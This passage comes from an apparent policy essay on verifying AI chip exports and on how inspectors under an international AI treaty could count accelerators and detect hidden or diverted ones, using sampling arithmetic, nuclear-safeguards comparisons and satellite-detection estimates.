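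Nvidia and other companies in an industry group called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. That argument is harder for Nvidia to make now that it requires some customers to use its own tracking software, although tracking 100,000 GPUs in cooperative data centres is easier than tracking chips held by a determined smuggler. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that the bill does not mandate a specific technology. A data centre with no internet connection, for example, could use on-site audits instead. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents methods that governments could introduce in about a year, which is also the deadline in the June text.

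Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* raises a more fundamental objection, that location reveals little about use. The equipment that Megaspeed reportedly rented to Alibaba is an example. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but a weaker one against checking location at all, since moving the chips to China is also illegal. The Commerce Department is dealing with remote use separately. On 16 November it issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

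On privacy, CAIS Action Fund says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let American law enforcement read encrypted messages through a built-in backdoor. The comparison seems strained, because a timed reply doesn't give anyone access to the data on a chip. But under the June text, the Commerce Department could keep its own record of every covered chip and its user, which fits poorly with the claim that location data would stay with companies. For a cloud company, the user's name may be more sensitive than the city the chip is in.

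Foreign buyers may also doubt American assurances. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator had met Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia says its GPUs have no remote off switch or built-in trackers, and customers can inspect the code of its monitoring program, which is better assurance than a denial alone. But IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip or limit its performance if its location could not be verified. A buyer planning to use a chip for several years might reasonably worry that a later law or update would add this. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also questions whether the Act's controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

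### When a chip does not reply

A smuggler can avoid sending an incriminating reply by keeping the chip off the internet or blocking the server's messages. The chip still works, but the regulator doesn't learn where it is. If the system only collects replies, its map would show honest owners' chips and omit the smuggler's.

A chip's failure to reply is informative if a reply was due, so the regulator needs a list of which chips exist, who has them and when each should next reply. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require notification when controlled chips are exported, re-exported or change owner, which would help keep the list up to date. An overdue reply would then be like a record of a cigarette lorry leaving with no record of it arriving. If the chip had replied before, investigators could also use its last reply to work out roughly when it disappeared and whom to ask.

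But many silent chips will have innocent explanations. Some will be in boxes waiting for installation, and others will be broken, switched off for repairs or behind a badly configured firewall. Suppose that 1 million exported chips should reply every month. Smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them, which never answer, and 2 percent of the other 995,000 also fail to answer:

5,000 diverted + 19,900 innocent = 24,900 overdue replies

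Only about one in five overdue replies would then come from a diverted chip. Investigators could improve those odds by looking for clusters. If 500 chips belonging to one new customer stop replying in the same week, that deserves a visit sooner than 500 scattered failures at long-established companies. Investigators could also give the owner a deadline to reconnect the chips. An honest owner can usually do this, while a smuggler would have to bring the chips back or invent an excuse.

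Under the June text, the final rule "may", but need not, require companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Without that requirement, an investigator might never learn of a missing reply. Even with it, BIS will need people to investigate, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

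Region locking would deal more directly with chips that don't reply to location checks. If a chip needed a new check every month to keep working, a smuggler who kept it offline would get little use from it unless he could break the lock. The lock would also let whoever runs the check shut down an honest customer's data centre, by mistake or on purpose. The June text doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require such a lock, so a smuggled chip that never replies could keep working for as long as its hardware lasts.

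## Hidden accelerators under an AI treaty

Export control officers look for traders and cloud companies that break the rules, but inspectors under a treaty to limit AI would have to check governments. A government that wanted to cheat could order its customs service, power companies and data centre owners to help hide its chips.

### What inspectors would have to show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each country declares its large AI clusters and what it runs on them. Inspectors must then verify that the declarations are true and that the country has left out nothing large, which the paper defines as thousands of advanced chips running for months. A country could do secret work on the chips in a declared data centre, though power meters and taps on the network cables might reveal it. It could also keep undeclared chips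 in a secret data centre, in a locked room inside a declared one, or scattered over many small sites.

A country planning to cheat would pick the route least likely to be noticed, so close monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if secret ones are easy to run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused on monitored facilities more than on controlling the supply of new chips or finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed to break an agreement shrinks.

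Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Each country would also have to hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval, and the body could demand custody records.

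*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar worldwide register, with a chain of custody for chips, checks on buyers and location verification after the sale. It compares verification to a tax audit. The comparison also suggests a weakness, since an auditor who has only the taxpayer's own return will not find income left off it.

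### Chips made, destroyed and found

To look for omissions, inspectors need a total that doesn't come from the country they are checking. They can then do this calculation:

chips made − chips destroyed − chips found = chips unexplained

Suppose makers' records show 1,200,000 accelerators delivered to a country, officials have certified the destruction of 50,000, and inspectors find 1,100,000. That leaves 50,000 unexplained. The same subtraction, done for one company, revealed Megaspeed's missing GPUs.

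Koopmanschap and Barten attempt a rough global version using Epoch AI's estimates. Makers have produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

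The limit is loose, partly because knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for about 15 percent of the chips, or 3 million. If a chip counts as found only when someone can name the building it is in, public sources leave about 17 million unaccounted for. The production total matters just as much, because a 5 percent error in 20.2 million is about a million chips, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten have left over at the end.

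Chip makers' own records should be far more accurate than outside estimates. Scher and colleagues would require chip makers and server builders to hand over several years of sales records. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point.

The number of chips destroyed before the treaty is harder to establish. An owner who threw away 500 burnt-out chips in 2024 probably has no proof, and an owner who hid 500 can claim to have thrown them away. From its start date, the draft treaty counts broken and surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction. For older losses, negotiators would probably have to accept that some chips will stay unexplained. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments pay for chips, including broken ones at a lower price, which would give owners a reason to bring out their scrap.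 Owners of smuggled chips would presumably also want an amnesty before registering them.

### How nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does this kind of accounting for nuclear material at more than 700 declared facilities. When the material is in sealed pieces, such as reactor fuel assemblies, inspectors can count the pieces and check their serial numbers. When it is a powder or a liquid, the operator has to weigh and sample it, and the measured amount rarely matches the books exactly. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for".

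Some difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is normal, because scales are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors ask whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain, which is harder to judge at bigger plants. At a plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 10 kg, and the IAEA estimates that about 8 kg could be enough for a bomb.

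Accelerators are more like fuel assemblies. None are lost as residue in pipes, so 1,000 chips in January should still be 1,000 in June. Once a country has made an accurate register, the number of chips unaccounted for should stay close to zero, and inspectors can investigate any gap chip by chip.

Chip factories are closer to the plutonium plant. Some chips fail their tests, and a factory could divert working chips by recording them as failures. Inspectors could check the factory's figures against its suppliers'. Suppose each accelerator needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If memory makers delivered 8.4 million stacks and the factory registered 1 million accelerators, 400,000 stacks would be left over, enough for another 50,000 accelerators. Breakage during assembly might explain some of them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only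 SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce this memory, so inspectors would have few suppliers' records to compare. Scher and colleagues caution that China is building its own supply chain.

Good records at declared sites don't reveal material that a country never declared. For years the IAEA checked the material Iraq had reported, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret programme to enrich uranium. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. They also describe how the agency checks a facility's design and visits during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could do the same at new data centres.

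Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, which gives nuclear inspectors an advantage that chip inspectors would lack. A lost or stolen chip has no comparable signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that such a chip is hard to tell apart from other computer parts at a distance.

### Three hundred chips out of a million

Inspectors wouldn't need to look at every registered chip. Both *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and Baker and colleagues propose random samples. Suppose a country has registered 1 million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors draw 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Each draw has a 99 percent chance of picking a chip that is still there, so the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

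1 − 0.99^300 = about 95 percent

The number of draws needed depends on the share of chips missing. If the country had moved only 1,000 chips, 300 draws would detect it about 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 draws for a 95 percent chance. They would need about 6,000 draws for the same chance of noticing 10,000 chips missing from a register of 20 million.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors draw individual chips. Examining all 288 chips in four racks of 72 would be more convenient, but a cheating country would probably remove whole racks. If 1 percent of the racks are gone, four draws have only about a 4 percent chance of hitting a missing one. The calculation also requires that the country have no time to fetch a missing chip or show the same chip at two sites. Cameras, or a ban on moving chips during the inspection, would help prevent this.

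Suppose the country also has 50,000 chips that it never registered. Inspectors can't draw a number that isn't on the list, so they have no chance of finding one of these chips, whether they draw 300 numbers or check all 1 million. Cigarettes from factories outside the EU's tracing system escape it in the same way.

Chips can be missing from the register because someone bought them before the treaty, because a factory didn't report them, or because the treaty doesn't count them. The draft treaty leaves sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so a thousand offices with 15 each would hold 15,000. The draft forbids linking or gathering such sets to get round the limit, but enforcing that ban would depend on someone noticing a violation.

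Whether inspectors can detect hidden chips therefore depends largely on who wrote the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which countries report their own chips and inspectors check a sample of those. Baker and colleagues would follow samples from manufacture to destruction, which implies a list that starts at the factory. If the 50,000 chips are on the makers' list, inspectors can learn about them without sampling, by comparing that list with the country's register and asking about the 50,000 serial numbers missing from the register.

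Custody checks should work fairly well for new chips, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of chips are already in use, however, and nobody has tracked them centrally. Baker and colleagues concede that custody checks on existing chips "would be a challenge", though inspectors could perhaps establish the location and owner of many of them retroactively.

Comparing the lists also fails if the maker takes part in the scheme. A government with its own chip factory could keep part of the output off both lists. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such plants are too large and complex. Under-reporting output at a known factory seems easier. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which gave inspectors 13 years of access to former missile plants. The inspectors could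 watch the gates, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile and sometimes X-ray it. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors at a chip plant would need to follow production inside the building.

Inspectors would have less need to find every chip if chips or servers stopped working without a fresh licence. Baker and colleagues also discuss this idea, which is close to region locking. The lock would have to withstand attempts by a government's engineers to disable it, and it would not affect accelerators that countries already own without one.

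### Where replicas would matter

Anti-counterfeiting is relevant when a country diverts registered chips, because the country has to put something in the empty slots, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did with replica servers. It has no bearing on hidden chips that were never registered, since nobody can test a chip that stays hidden.

The 95 percent figure depends on inspectors recognising a missing chip. If the country fills all 10,000 slots with replicas and inspectors only read the labels, their chance of noticing drops to zero. Even a mediocre test would restore most of that chance. With a test that exposes half of the replicas examined, inspectors would have about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one in 300 draws, and with a test that exposes 80 percent, they would have a 91 percent chance.

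The test must also show that the chip is the specific one listed on the register. Otherwise, one genuine H100 could be relabeled to stand in for several others as inspectors moved from site to site. Baker and colleagues suggest unique identifiers that are hard to fake. These could be the secret keys used for timed replies or the physical fingerprints that researchers have proposed for GPUs, if either proves secure against a government.

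Replicas could do more lasting damage when sent for destruction than when installed in a rack, where a later inspection might still expose them. Suppose a country sends 50,000 old chips to be shredded, 5,000 of them replicas, and keeps the 5,000 real chips at a secret site. Officials certify that they destroyed 50,000 chips, the accounts balance, and nobody has a reason to look for the missing 5,000. Inspectors therefore have to test chips before shredding them. If they test 30 chips drawn at random from the 50,000, they have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one replica.

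Many of the chips will be broken, though, and a dead chip can't sign a message or run a test program. Inspectors would have to use the laboratory tests for counterfeit electronic parts instead. A careful cheat could pass some of these tests by buying real dead chips as scrap and relabelling them with the numbers of working ones. The draft treaty would forbid salvaging and reselling parts from discarded chips without permission, which should make such scrap harder to get.

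Without authentication, a country cheating on a treaty would have little need to hide its purchases. It could buy accelerators openly, register them and later swap them for replicas. Good tests at declared sites and at the shredder would prevent this, leaving the country to cheat only with chips that were never registered.

### Can a large cluster stay hidden?

One could argue that unregistered chips are less of a worry because the electricity use and heat of any cluster big enough to matter would reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts and conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above that size.

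Cooling equipment can reveal a large data centre in satellite images. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The conclusion about satellites rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and one was a university cluster that presumably nobody was trying to hide.

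Estimates for hidden sites are less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious and suggests that searching for data centres may work if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter.

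All these figures refer to a single site. A government could divide 10,000 chips among ten buildings that each look like a supermarket from above. Training one model across several sites is less efficient, but the techniques are improving. The government could also put the cluster where heavy power use is normal. An American government survey identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data centre.

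The argument from power also fails for chips that are switched off. A country might keep a reserve of boxed chips to use if it leaves the treaty. Ten thousand H100-equivalents are about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These would fill about 56 racks like the one in the Shanghai loan filing, and could be stored in a modest warehouse. To use them, the country would still need a site with enough power and cooling, but a declared data centre might already provide both.

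The people working on a secret AI project are harder to hide than its hardware. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that AI companies had listed for some of their models. They found 287 for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Anyone on a project of that size could reveal it. But a secret project could copy published methods with a much smaller team, and a government can choose loyal staff and watch them. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of engineers such a project needs. They suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that whistle-blowers have a safe chance to speak. It is impossible to judge from public information how much intelligence agencies could discover on their own.

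How large a hidden stock would matter depends on the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues calculate how long different-sized clusters would take to reach their limit of 10^24 operations, assuming the chips run at half their maximum 8-bit speed. Other proposals set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27, and the table also gives times scaled up to those limits.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power when running | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
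|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 117 days |

With a limit of 10^24 operations, a country could break the treaty in under two weeks with 1,000 hidden H100s, which satellites would probably miss. That wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations to train, and Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level they expected to be dangerous with the methods of 2025. With a limit of 10^27, breaking the treaty within a year would take more than 30,000 H100s, and a single site of that size would be much harder to hide.

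Better methods would shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 10,000 hidden H100s could do in about four months what would have taken 3.2 years. This is why their draft also restricts AI research, which may be harder to police than chips. But accelerators typically last only a few years, and a country couldn't easily replace its hidden ones if inspectors tracked all new production.

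Tracking new chips would also make the first count the most important, because a country would have to hide its stock before or during that count. Scher and colleagues propose registering clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They acknowledge that registering clusters in stages might give countries more opportunity to hide chips.

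To rule out 100,000 hidden chips, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million made so far. They may be able to do that with the makers' records and real cooperation. Ruling out 1,000 would mean accounting for all but 0.005 percent, and chips scrapped without records could easily exceed that share on their own. A treaty with a limit as low as 10^24 would therefore have to depend heavily on whistle-blowers and intelligence agencies to find the last few thousand chips.
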